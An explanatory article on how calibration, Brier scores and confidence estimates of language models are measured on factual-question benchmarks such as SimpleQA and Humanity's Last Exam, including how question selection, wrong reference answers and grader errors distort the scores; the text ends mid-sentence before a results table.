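# Calibration and Brier scores in testing language models on factual questions

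## What calibration means for answers to factual questions

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the forecast events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70 of every 100 days that were given a 70% chance of rain. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can likewise give a probability that each of their answers to factual questions is right. A tester who has the correct answers can compare those probabilities with how often the answers are right. The comparison matters because language models write false answers as fluently as true ones, so a reader who doesn't already know the fact has little else to judge an answer by.

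### One question and its two numbers

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) of OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. One question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct, is Michio Sugeno. If the prompt also requests a confidence percentage, a model might answer "Michio Sugeno" with 70% confidence. A grader, which can be a person, a fixed rule or a second language model, would then compare the answer with the reference and mark it correct.

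The tester now has a confidence of 0.70 and a correctness label of 1. *Confidence* means the probability that the model's answer is correct, however the tester obtained it. A confidence that the model writes when asked, like the 70% here, is a *stated confidence*. The *correctness label* is 1 if the grader marks the answer correct and 0 if wrong. If the model had answered "John Hopfield" with the same 70%, the confidence would still have been 0.70, but the correctness label would have been 0.

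Neither outcome shows whether 70% was a good figure, since an answer with a 70% chance of being right is wrong three times in ten. Calibration only shows up over many answers. *Accuracy* is the share of answers that the grader marks correct, and a model is perfectly calibrated when, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p.

When a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.70 are correct, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

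The crudest check on calibration is the *calibration gap*, mean confidence minus accuracy. A model is overconfident if the gap is positive and underconfident if it is negative. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found mean confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%, a gap of +0.09. The gap can be much larger on harder questions. When Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to resolve 87 open conjectures in geometry, its mean stated chance of success was 0.617 and its success rate was 0.103, a gap of +0.51. Those were research problems, so this isn't an estimate of the same model's gap on factual questions about award winners and dates.

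A gap near zero is weak evidence of calibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Michael and colleagues found most models overconfident on law-school logic problems and underconfident on science trivia, and a test that mixed the two in the right proportion would have shown almost no gap at all. (The term itself also needs watching: in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) "calibration gap" is the difference between the reliability of a model's confidence and that of people's confidence in the model.)

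### Ten answers from three models

Suppose that three invented models each answer the same ten questions.

| Model | Confidences | Correct answers | Mean confidence | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 on all ten | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 on all ten | 7 | 0.95 | +0.25 |
| C | 0.80 on five, 0.20 on five | 4 of the first five, 1 of the others | 0.50 | 0 |

Models A and B have the same accuracy, and only A is calibrated. Model C is calibrated too, with two fewer correct answers than either. So knowing a model's accuracy does not settle its calibration, and the reverse holds as well. (Ten answers are enough to illustrate the definitions and far too few to test a real model. If every answer had exactly a 70% chance of being right, the model would still get seven out of ten only about 27% of the time.)

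How much the difference matters depends on what the user does with the answers. Suppose that looking up an answer takes two minutes and always settles the matter, while an uncorrected error wastes eight minutes later. Looking up an answer saves time on average when the chance of error times eight exceeds two, so the user looks up every answer with confidence below 0.75. With model B, every answer has confidence 0.95, so the user looks up nothing and loses 24 minutes to three errors. With model A, the user looks up all ten answers, which takes 20 minutes. Model C is the least accurate of the three but takes the least time to use, 18 minutes, because the user spends ten minutes looking up the five answers at 0.20 and loses eight to the one error among the other five.

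Accuracy still matters when a model is perfectly calibrated. A model that is right once in ten times and gives every answer a confidence of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated, but its user has to look up every answer, as they would without a model. Model A is no better if each error loses the user eight minutes. If each error loses only five, the threshold drops to 0.60, and the user can accept all of model A's answers unchecked and expect to lose 15 minutes, while the model that is right once in ten still takes 20 minutes to check. Calibration alone also doesn't make confidence useful for choosing which answers to check. Model A gives all ten answers the same confidence, whereas model C's confidences separate a group that is mostly right from one that is mostly wrong. In the Brier score, this separation is called *resolution*.

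Software can apply the same kind of threshold to decide when to send a hard question to a stronger model, ask for human review, or decline to answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, lists these uses. Unlike a program, people may not always follow their threshold, and how an interface displays uncertainty affects how they respond to it. In the experiment behind *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants agreed with the AI more often when uncertainty was marked on individual tokens (words or pieces of words), and they clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches when it was marked on the relations within an answer. The arithmetic above therefore shows what users can gain from good confidences if they act on them.

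### Declining to answer, and hallucination

A model can also decline to answer. "I don't know" is an *abstention*, and so is a reply that only tells the user to search the web. An abstention contains no answer to grade, so it has no correctness label and is left out of the calibration figures unless the tester adopts a rule for it. Two models with similar accuracy can have very different *wrong-answer rates* (wrong answers divided by all questions) if one abstains much more often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models from that year on SimpleQA. The model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong.

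Here *hallucination* means a confident false answer to a question with a known answer. In an example from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong answer when asked what PGGB stands for. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for fluent text that is unsupported, incorrect or inconsistent, in summaries and computer code as well as in answers.

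If a hallucination is a confident wrong answer, then the wrong answer "John Hopfield" is a hallucination at 95% confidence but not at 20%, which warns the reader that the answer may be wrong. Testers who count hallucinations this way have to choose a threshold for "confident" and state it. Many published rates don't use a threshold. OpenAI, for example, counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, whatever confidence the model would have given.

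Kalai and colleagues also write that models which do not hallucinate "should be poorly calibrated", but they use the word differently from tests of this kind. They mean that the probabilities such a model gives to pieces of text should be a poor match for how common such text is in its training data. For example, a model might reply "I don't know" where the training text would have supplied a birthday. The confidences that model states can still be perfectly calibrated.

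### A short history

People measured calibration before language models existed, and much of the work comes from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that a forecaster at the US Weather Bureau could not improve by "hedging" or "playing the system". His score averages the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. Ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who gave 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

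Brier also grouped a series of 85 forecasts by probability and compared the probabilities in each group with how often it rained. The two were related, though the forecaster's scale needed adjusting. He added that a good match was not enough, because forecasts near 0 or 1 are generally the most useful. A forecaster who always gives the average chance of rain is like model A.

In 2021 Jiang, Araki and colleagues tested the calibration of T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* These were strong public models at the time, though very weak by current standards. The researchers took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the candidate answers, and found the models badly calibrated, with many confidences close to 0 or 1. They also found a simple partial fix, which was to divide the model's raw scores by one constant fitted on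 other questions. This flattens the probabilities without changing their order, so the model picks the same answers. On a hard multiple-choice set, the fix cut the *expected calibration error*, the average distance between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, from 0.144 to 0.075. Accuracy stayed at 43.1%, which shows that calibration can improve without a change in accuracy. The study left out questions with free-form answers because the researchers had no good way to grade paraphrases of correct answers.

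A year later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, extended the work to free-form answers by having models judge their own answers. For the Rosenblatt question, the tester would show the model its own "Michio Sugeno" as a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability the model gives to "true". Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%; with examples, their calibration became reasonably good. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models in the study were well calibrated. Larger models were more accurate and better calibrated, but Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the tasks in BIG Bench, a large collection of tests.

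SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, measures calibration as well as accuracy. Wei and colleagues asked each model for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage. Answers given with higher confidence were right more often, and larger models were better calibrated than smaller models from the same family, but accuracy was consistently well below stated confidence. o1-preview, the best model at the time, answered 42.7% of the questions correctly. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later found wrong reference answers and redundant questions in the original, and produced a cleaned set of 1,000 questions called *SimpleQA Verified*.

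### The steps of a test

A calibration test on factual questions runs in this order:

1. Choose the questions and their reference answers, and load them into the test program.
2. Put each question to the model and keep the full response.
3. Obtain a confidence for each answer, in the same reply or by a separate method.
4. Grade each response as correct, wrong or abstaining, and record a label of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
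5. Pair each confidence with its label, using a rule fixed in advance for replies that the program cannot read.
6. Compute accuracy, the wrong-answer rate, the calibration gap, the expected calibration error and the Brier score.
7. Report the scores together with the number of questions loaded, answered and left out.

The Rosenblatt question goes through all seven steps as one row. It adds 0.70 to the total confidence and 1 to the count of correct answers, and its squared difference, (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09, goes into the Brier score.

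The rule in step 5 can change the result. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace every refusal or unreadable reply with a randomly chosen option at 25% confidence. They argue that leaving these replies out would make the models that refuse most on difficult questions look better than they are. This is a substitution, but they disclose it, and it replaces a model's response to a genuine question.

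Substituted benchmark data enters at step 1, during loading. *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"* describes the code that accompanies the work of Kalai and colleagues. The code downloads SimpleQA from public storage, queries four models, grades the outputs and draws the plots. If a download fails, a program may stop, or it may be written to continue with synthetic fallback items, which are made-up questions, answers or labels that replace the ones it could not load. If it continues, the other six steps run as usual and produce a full set of scores.

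## Choosing the questions and grading the answers

The people who make a benchmark choose its questions and reference answers, and a grader checks whether each response matches the reference. These choices and the grading affect the correctness labels, so a well-calibrated model can look overconfident if the benchmark keeps only hard questions or the grader marks correct answers wrong.

### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

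Human annotators wrote SimpleQA's questions and gave each one a reference answer and a link to a web page that supports it. Wei and colleagues wanted questions with a single answer that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has two right answers, Chicago and a law firm, so the question has to ask for the city or the company. The annotators also saw how four OpenAI models answered each question, and could keep the question only if at least one of the four was wrong.

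A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first one's answer. The question stayed only if the two answers agreed and the annotators' sources came from at least two different websites. As a last check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. The researchers read all 56. Fifteen were right after all, and in 13 cases the annotator had given an incomplete answer or misread a source. The other 28 came from faults in the benchmark: ambiguous questions, reputable sources that disagree, or questions with two right answers. (John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.)

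Wei and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 3% from this check. The true rate may be higher, because the check could not detect an error that all three annotators copied from the same page, and Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

SimpleQA's grader is a ChatGPT model that receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and assigns one of three grades. One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. "Wout Weghorst" is *correct*. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is *incorrect*, because part of it contradicts the reference. "I don't know the answer to that question" is *not attempted*, the benchmark's term for an abstention.

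### What SimpleQA Verified changed

Haas and colleagues cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions in these steps:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' crawlers | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and those whose sources conflict | 1,073 |
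| Remove the easiest questions for three leading models | 1,000 |

The duplicates affect calibration more than their number suggests. In the original, 119 of the 4,326 questions are about when Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that doesn't know these dates will probably miss nearly all of them. If it guesses each time with 60% confidence and is always wrong, these questions add 119 × 0.60 / 4,326, or about 1.7 points, to its calibration gap. The duplicates also make the result look more certain than it is, since 119 near-copies carry much less information than 119 unrelated questions.

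Haas and colleagues also compared the reference answers with the original sources and with the answers of models that could search the web. They corrected some references and dropped 145 of 1,218 questions as ambiguous or impossible to reconcile. That is 12%, four times the error rate Wei and colleagues had estimated. The difference may come partly from stricter checking and partly from the earlier steps, in which Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that models got wrong. Models are especially likely to be marked wrong when the reference answer is bad.

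### FACTS Parametric and TruthfulQA

SimpleQA's questions are obscure by design, and few users would ask them. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, based their FACTS Parametric set on what users ask. It has 2,104 questions with answers in Wikipedia, such as "kevin abstract hometown" (Corpus Christi, Texas). Half of the questions are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

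To build it, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web for a provisional answer to each question. Five models with downloadable weights then tried the questions without search, and a question stayed only if none of the five matched the provisional answer. Next, three people checked every question and answer. This check has to catch the wrong provisional answers, because a filter like this lets many through. The researchers went on to test commercial models, none of which was among the five used for filtering. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 76.4% correctly, so questions that five models fail can still be easy for a stronger one.

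TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite a model to repeat common misconceptions, and researchers often use it to measure hallucination. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue against this use in *HalluLens*. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it was given. A popular misconception is consistent with the training data, so by their definition a model that repeats it is mistaken but not hallucinating. A definition that counts any confident false answer as a hallucination would include misconceptions repeated with confidence.

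Their objections to the labels hold under either definition. The reference answer to "In which countries in Asia is weed legal?" is that recreational use is illegal in all of them. That stopped being true for a time when Thailand decriminalised cannabis, and the question doesn't mention recreational use. The usual scoring method, MC1, also doesn't measure what the model would write. It picks whichever answer on a fixed list the model gives the highest probability, so it can pick a false answer over a true one because the false one is closer to the model's usual tone.

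Bang and colleagues examined the errors of Llama 3.1 405B and judged that more than 200 answers marked wrong under MC1, about a quarter of the test, could have been right. If all of them were, the model's measured accuracy would be about 25 points too low, and a calibrated model would appear overconfident by the same amount. The questions have also appeared in training data, so a model may score well only because it has seen them before. Bang and colleagues think SimpleQA is a better substitute for a hallucination test because most of its answers are in Wikipedia and its grading separates refusals from errors.

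### How selecting hard questions distorts calibration

Suppose a model states 80% confidence on every question in a pool. It is always right on half of them and right 60% of the time on each of the others. Its accuracy is (100% + 60%) / 2 = 80%, so it is calibrated. If a benchmark keeps only the harder half, the same model's accuracy falls to 60% while its confidence stays at 80%, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on that benchmark.

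If the benchmark's makers run the model once and drop every question it gets right, they lose all of the first half and keep about 40% of the second, without having to know which half is which. On a fresh run, the model gets 60% of the remaining questions right.

The model's confidences are partly to blame for this. Another model with the same accuracy might state 100% on the first half and 60% on the second. That model is calibrated on the pool and stays calibrated on the second half alone. In general, a filter leaves calibration intact if, at every confidence p,

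P(answer is correct | confidence = p, question kept) = p.

This holds when the confidence already reflects whatever made the kept questions hard, but there is evidence that it often doesn't. Michael and colleagues tested models on a task with four levels of difficulty and found that the models' confidence changed too little from level to level, and that they tended to be underconfident when the task got easier. Models like that will look overconfident on almost any set of questions chosen because they are hard.

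If a benchmark keeps only the questions a model got wrong, and the model gives the same answers when tested again, it will look badly calibrated even if it was perfectly calibrated on the full set of questions. Such a model is wrong on 40% of the answers it gives at 60% confidence. If the benchmark keeps only the questions it got wrong, its accuracy at 60% confidence is zero.

SimpleQA's filter is milder, because it removes only the questions that all four models got right. Suppose that each model answers 80% of a pool correctly, that their errors are independent, and that each model always gives the same answer to a given question. All four are then right on 0.8⁴ = 41% of the questions. Once these are removed, each model's accuracy is (0.80 − 0.41) / 0.59, or 66%, so the filter adds 14 points to the calibration gap of a model that was calibrated on the pool. If the models all miss the same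 questions, the filter removes every question they got right, and their accuracy on the rest is zero.

The filter probably accounts for some of the overconfidence that Wei and colleagues measured in OpenAI's models. They reported no results for the questions that the annotators dropped, so the size of the effect is unknown. The filter does not explain why models from other companies also did poorly on the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which played no part in the selection, answered 28.9% correctly, against 38.2% for GPT-4o. Claude declined to answer far more often, and of the questions that each model attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o 38.0%. The questions are obscure, and a model could have lowered its stated confidence to reflect that.

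Humanity's Last Exam has a much stricter filter. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, describes how they collected the exam's 2,500 questions. One is how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A question with an exact answer could enter only if every model in the filter got it wrong. Those models included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A multiple-choice question could enter only if no more than one model got it right, which allowed for lucky guesses. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter, and human reviewers chose among them.

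GPT-4o's accuracy of 2.7% and o1's 8.0% on the finished exam are therefore mostly a result of how the questions were selected. The developers say the low scores are partly by design, and they attribute the few correct answers to models' inconsistency from one run to the next. A model whose score is lowered this way will look badly overconfident unless it gives nearly every answer a confidence close to zero, even if it was calibrated over all the questions the contributors tried.

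The filter explains why accuracy is low, but not why models are confident in their wrong answers. Newer models provide a partial check because they weren't used to select the questions. GPT-5, which the developers tested after the exam's release, got 25.3% right and still had a reported calibration error of 50%. The filter explains less of that error, though GPT-5 may well share some weaknesses with the older models. Testing whether a model's confidences are well calibrated in ordinary use requires a sample of ordinary questions, including easy ones.

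### What wrong reference answers do to the scores

Label errors do the most damage to models that are confident and usually right. Take a calibrated model that gives every answer 95% confidence. With perfect labels, 95% of its answers have a squared difference of 0.05² and 5% have one of 0.95², so its expected Brier score is

0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475.

Now suppose that 3% of the labels, chosen at random, are the wrong way round. The share of answers marked correct becomes 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.923, and the expected score rises by half:

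0.923 × 0.0025 + 0.077 × 0.9025 = 0.0718.

If a model's confidence p is calibrated and a share e of the labels is reversed, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + e(2p − 1)². The second term is the amount the reversed labels add to the score. It is zero at 50% confidence and grows as confidence approaches 0% or 100%.

| Calibrated confidence | Brier score, perfect labels | Brier score, 3% reversed | Share marked correct, 3% reversed |
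|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.2100 | 0.2148 | 0.688 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0718 | 0.923 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0387 | 0.961 |

Wrong labels on 3% of questions almost quadruple the Brier score for answers given at 99% confidence. That error rate made little difference when the best models got fewer than half of SimpleQA's questions right, but it can determine which of two models scores better when both are right 95% of the time.

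Most real label errors mark correct responses as wrong. A wrong reference answer does this to almost every correct response, but it marks a wrong response as correct only if the model made the same mistake. If 3% of correct answers at 95% confidence get a label of 0 and no wrong answers get a label of 1, the expected Brier score is slightly worse, at 0.073.

Selecting hard questions increases the share that have wrong reference answers. Suppose that 30 questions in a pool of 1,000 have wrong reference answers, and that a model gets 80% of the other 970 right. It fails 194 of those and very likely the 30 as well. A benchmark made from these 224 failures would have wrong reference answers for 13% of its questions, compared with 3% in the pool. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) documents the same effect in image recognition. On the ImageNet-Hard benchmark, between 42% and 48% of the errors made by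 the five most accurate models were on images that the paper's audit flagged as mislabelled.

Humanity's Last Exam combines expert questions with a strict filter, and its developers estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. For a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Disagreement doesn't prove an error, and the developers say some reviewers missed an old paper or a basic concept that settled the matter. Still, a model that was right about everything could easily score well below 100% on this exam, and its high confidence would then count against it.

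Bad labels tend to stay in use because other benchmarks copy them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) offers a way to find them without checking every question. Stronger models are right more often than weaker ones on a sound question, so the reference answer is suspect if stronger models are marked wrong more often. Of the questions this method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. A tester with results from many models can use the same idea to decide which questions to check by hand.

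### Hedged, approximate and partial answers

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on only two. Short answers like "Michio Sugeno" are easy to grade, but longer ones are harder. To find the difficult cases, Haas and colleagues had the same grader mark each response ten times. They then read the responses whose grades varied most. Some were correct but added other facts. Others gave a rough number, claimed that the information did not exist, or evaded the question without quite refusing to answer.

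Asked to name Barack Obama's children, a model might hedge by replying that they are Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia. This reply is incorrect under SimpleQA's original grading instructions but counts as not attempted under the revised ones, because the model never settles on an answer. The choice of rule changes the calibration gap. If a model gives 700 correct answers, 250 wrong ones and 50 hedged ones like this, its accuracy is 70% when the hedged answers count as wrong and 73.7% when they count as abstentions and are excluded from the calculation.

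Under both sets of instructions, a response that commits to a false answer is graded incorrect, however doubtful it sounds. This suits a calibration test, where doubt should lower the stated confidence without affecting the grade. Removing the stated confidence before grading is safest, because the grader could mistake "20%" for a refusal.

**Approximate answers.** The original instructions require a number to be right to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference is "120k", 115k and 124k are both correct. If it is 8,282, the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, 8,333 is wrong, although it is off by only 0.6%. Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with an accepted range for each question, so 8,333 is now correct. Counts up to 50 must be exact, medium-sized quantities can be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%.

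**Partial answers.** With three grades (correct, incorrect and not attempted), the label for an incomplete answer can depend on its wording. If a question asks for the names of two children, "Malia" alone is incorrect, while a response that names Malia and admits to not knowing the other child is not attempted. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) added the label "partially" for answers that are right but at a different level of detail, such as a year where the reference has a full date. This made the grading more stable. They excluded these answers, and those the grader could not assess, from the accuracy figures. Together, the two groups made up less than 5% of responses.

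The simplest grader is a program that accepts only an exact match with the reference answer, but it can reject many correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports on a set of 115 correct and 26 wrong answers. Exact matching rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones, giving a measured accuracy of 48% instead of the true 82%. Accepting any response that contained the reference answer reduced the wrongful rejections to 19 but also accepted two wrong answers.

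Grading errors can reverse a comparison between two methods of obtaining a model's confidence. Suppose one method assigns a confidence of 0.90 to a correct answer and another assigns 0.50. The squared differences between confidence and grade are 0.01 and 0.25 if the grader accepts the answer, but 0.81 and 0.25 if the grader rejects it. Enough wrongful rejections will give the less confident method a lower, and therefore better, Brier score.

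A language model grades better than fixed rules, though how much better depends on the answers. On whole-number answers in *KCSAT-ML* (2026), fixed rules and a model grader agreed on 99.31% of responses. On legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model grader agreed with human graders on only 88.3%. In nearly all the disagreements, people accepted an answer that the model rejected, often because it was not specific enough. The people marked 72.0% of the answers correct and the model 62.1%, so a tested model with a mean confidence of 0.72 would have appeared overconfident by about 0.10 solely because of the grader.

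A tester can correct for this by grading a random sample by hand. If a is the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, b the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and M the accuracy it reports, then

true accuracy = (M − b) / (1 − a − b).

On the legal questions, the grader marks 15% of correct answers wrong (a = 0.15) and 3.2% of wrong answers correct (b = 0.032). Adjusting for these errors raises the measured accuracy from 0.621 to 0.72, which corrects the calibration gap. Correcting the Brier score also requires the error rates at each level of confidence, since a grader may make more mistakes on the long, hesitant answers that come with low confidence.

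Language models can also grade the same response differently from one run to the next. Cheng and colleagues take three grades for each response and average them, and they let the grader answer "unknown" when it can't tell. A calibration test that needs a label of 0 or 1 can use the majority grade instead.

Grading an answer again, or having a second person grade it, does not catch a mistake if each grading uses the same wrong rule. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that its human raters had marked many requests for clarification, such as a reply asking which team the user meant, as wrong answers. Two raters had graded the same 19 of these replies, and they agreed on all 19. The researchers reread 468 replies, regraded 247 of them as abstentions, and replaced the figures they had already published.

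Even a grader that applies its rules perfectly only checks whether a response agrees with the reference answer. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares several automatic methods with human judgements of whether answers are true, and finds that the methods closest to the reference mostly err by labelling true answers as hallucinations. The person checking the hand-graded sample should therefore look up the facts, because they won't notice a wrong reference answer if they only compare responses with it.

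## Getting a confidence from the model

A reply such as "Michio Sugeno" doesn't include a confidence. The tester can ask the model for one, calculate one from the model's token probabilities, or ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives that answer. Four methods are common, and they can give very different confidences for the same answer.

| Method | Extra cost per question | Access needed | Typical failure |
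|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A few more words in the reply | Text only | Nearly every answer gets a high figure |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | None | Token probabilities | The figure depends on wording and length |
| Probability that the answer is true | One short call | Token probabilities | The figure is close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong |
| Agreement among samples | From 3 to 100 more answers | Text only | A mistake the model always makes looks certain |

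### Stated confidence

The tester asks for a confidence number in the prompt, and the program reads it from the reply. This works with any model that returns text, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues could use it on all 15 of their models.

The confidences that models state usually cluster near the maximum. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state a confidence close to the maximum more than 90% of the time when the prompt only asks for a percentage. If such a model is right 60% of the time, its calibration gap is nearly +0.40, and no threshold will separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

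The wording of the request matters even for strong models. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, took answers that DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had already given to 99 trivia questions and asked for a confidence in each answer in three ways. Two of the requests were paraphrases of each other, and the third asked how likely the answer was to be wrong. Changing the request shifted the confidence by 0.04 to 0.08 on average and moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.80. A tester should therefore fix the wording before seeing any labels and publish it with the results.

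### The probability of the answer's tokens

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer. If "Michio Sugeno" is three tokens with probabilities 0.50, 0.90 and 0.98, the product is 0.44. Some testers instead take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.76 here, so that answers don't get a lower confidence just for being long.

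Neither number is the probability that the answer is true. The product is the probability of writing exactly those words. If the model would have written "Professor Michio Sugeno" another 20% of the time, its total probability for that answer is at least 0.64. Length is a worse problem, because a response of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a product of about 0.00004.

Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems, because the tester can read the probabilities of the letters A to D. The program usually divides each probability by the total of the four so that they add up to 1. This method costs nothing extra, but some providers don't return token probabilities. For that reason, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had to leave Llama 4 out of this part of their comparison in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*.

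### The probability that the answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues' method, usually written P(True), uses a second call to ask the model whether its own answer is true or false. If the model gives the token "true" a probability of 0.63 and "false" 0.27, the confidence is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27) = 0.70. The length of the answer no longer matters, since the program reads only one token. Without access to token probabilities, the tester can ask for a number in the second call, as Meyer and colleagues did, but that is another kind of stated confidence.

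A model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) presented the same answers to six open-weight models as either the model's own or the user's. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. P(True) was 16 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The difference was 18 points for stated percentages and 27 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

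They recommend presenting the answer as the user's, which reduced calibration error for every model and method. But they asked about all four options of each question, so three quarters of the answers they scored were wrong, and almost anything that lowers confidence would have helped. The same change could worsen calibration when a model rates only the answer it chose. DeepSeek Flash was already too cautious in Meyer and colleagues' second call, with a mean confidence of 0.776 and an accuracy of 0.909.

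### Agreement among repeated samples

The tester can ask the same question several times and use the share of replies that agree as the confidence. This requires that the replies can differ, which depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token, so every reply should be the same and every confidence would be 1.

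Suppose ten replies to the Rosenblatt question are "Michio Sugeno" four times, "Sugeno" twice, "John Hopfield" three times and "Geoffrey Hinton" once. Comparing the exact text gives "Michio Sugeno" a confidence of 0.40. Grouping by meaning combines the first two answers and gives 0.60. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) group replies by having a second language model reduce each one to a short standard answer. They draw 50 replies per question, take the largest group as the model's answer, and grade that. Another option is to grade one original answer and count how many further samples match it. Either way, the grade and the confidence must refer to the same answer.

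A share of a few replies is only an estimate of how often the model would give that answer. If the true rate is p and the tester draws n samples, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

At p = 0.5, the standard error of a confidence estimated by repeated sampling is 0.16 for ten samples, 0.07 for 50 and 0.05 for 100. This error also worsens the Brier score by p(1 − p)/n on average, which is 0.025 for ten samples at p = 0.5.

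With very few samples, a calibrated model can look badly overconfident. Suppose that on every question a model gives one particular answer half the time, and that this answer is right on half the questions. Three extra samples will all match that answer on one question in eight. The answer then gets a confidence of 1.00, but it is right on only half of those questions.

More samples reduce this error, but they don't help with a mistake the model makes every time. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers per question. All three matched the original for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight.

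### SimpleQA's two experiments

In 2024 Wei and colleagues used two of these methods to measure calibration on SimpleQA. For stated confidence, they sorted the answers into 15 equal intervals and compared confidence with accuracy in each. Stated confidence was too high for every model.

In the other experiment, each model answered each question 100 times at temperature 1. The most frequent answer was kept, and the results were divided by quantile into 30 groups, each with about the same number of questions. (The choice of groups affects the measured calibration error.) Accuracy rose with frequency for every model. For o1-preview the two were roughly equal, so it was close to calibrated by this method, although it had been overconfident by the first.

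The second result may make the model look slightly better calibrated than it is. Wei and colleagues grouped the answers by matching text, so the same answer worded in two ways counted as two answers, each with a lower frequency. If o1-preview often varied its wording, grouping by meaning would have given higher confidences and shown more overconfidence. The method also takes a lot of compute, because 100 replies to each of 4,326 questions come to 432,600 replies per model.

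### Free answers and answer options

Some benchmarks let the model write any answer, and others offer a list. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested how much this matters for stated confidence, using nine models and three sets of questions: SimpleQA, the easier FaVIQ, and TriviaQA, the easiest. Each model answered every question freely, and then again with four options, one correct and three plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o-mini. These are some of the results, with the expected calibration error as ECE:

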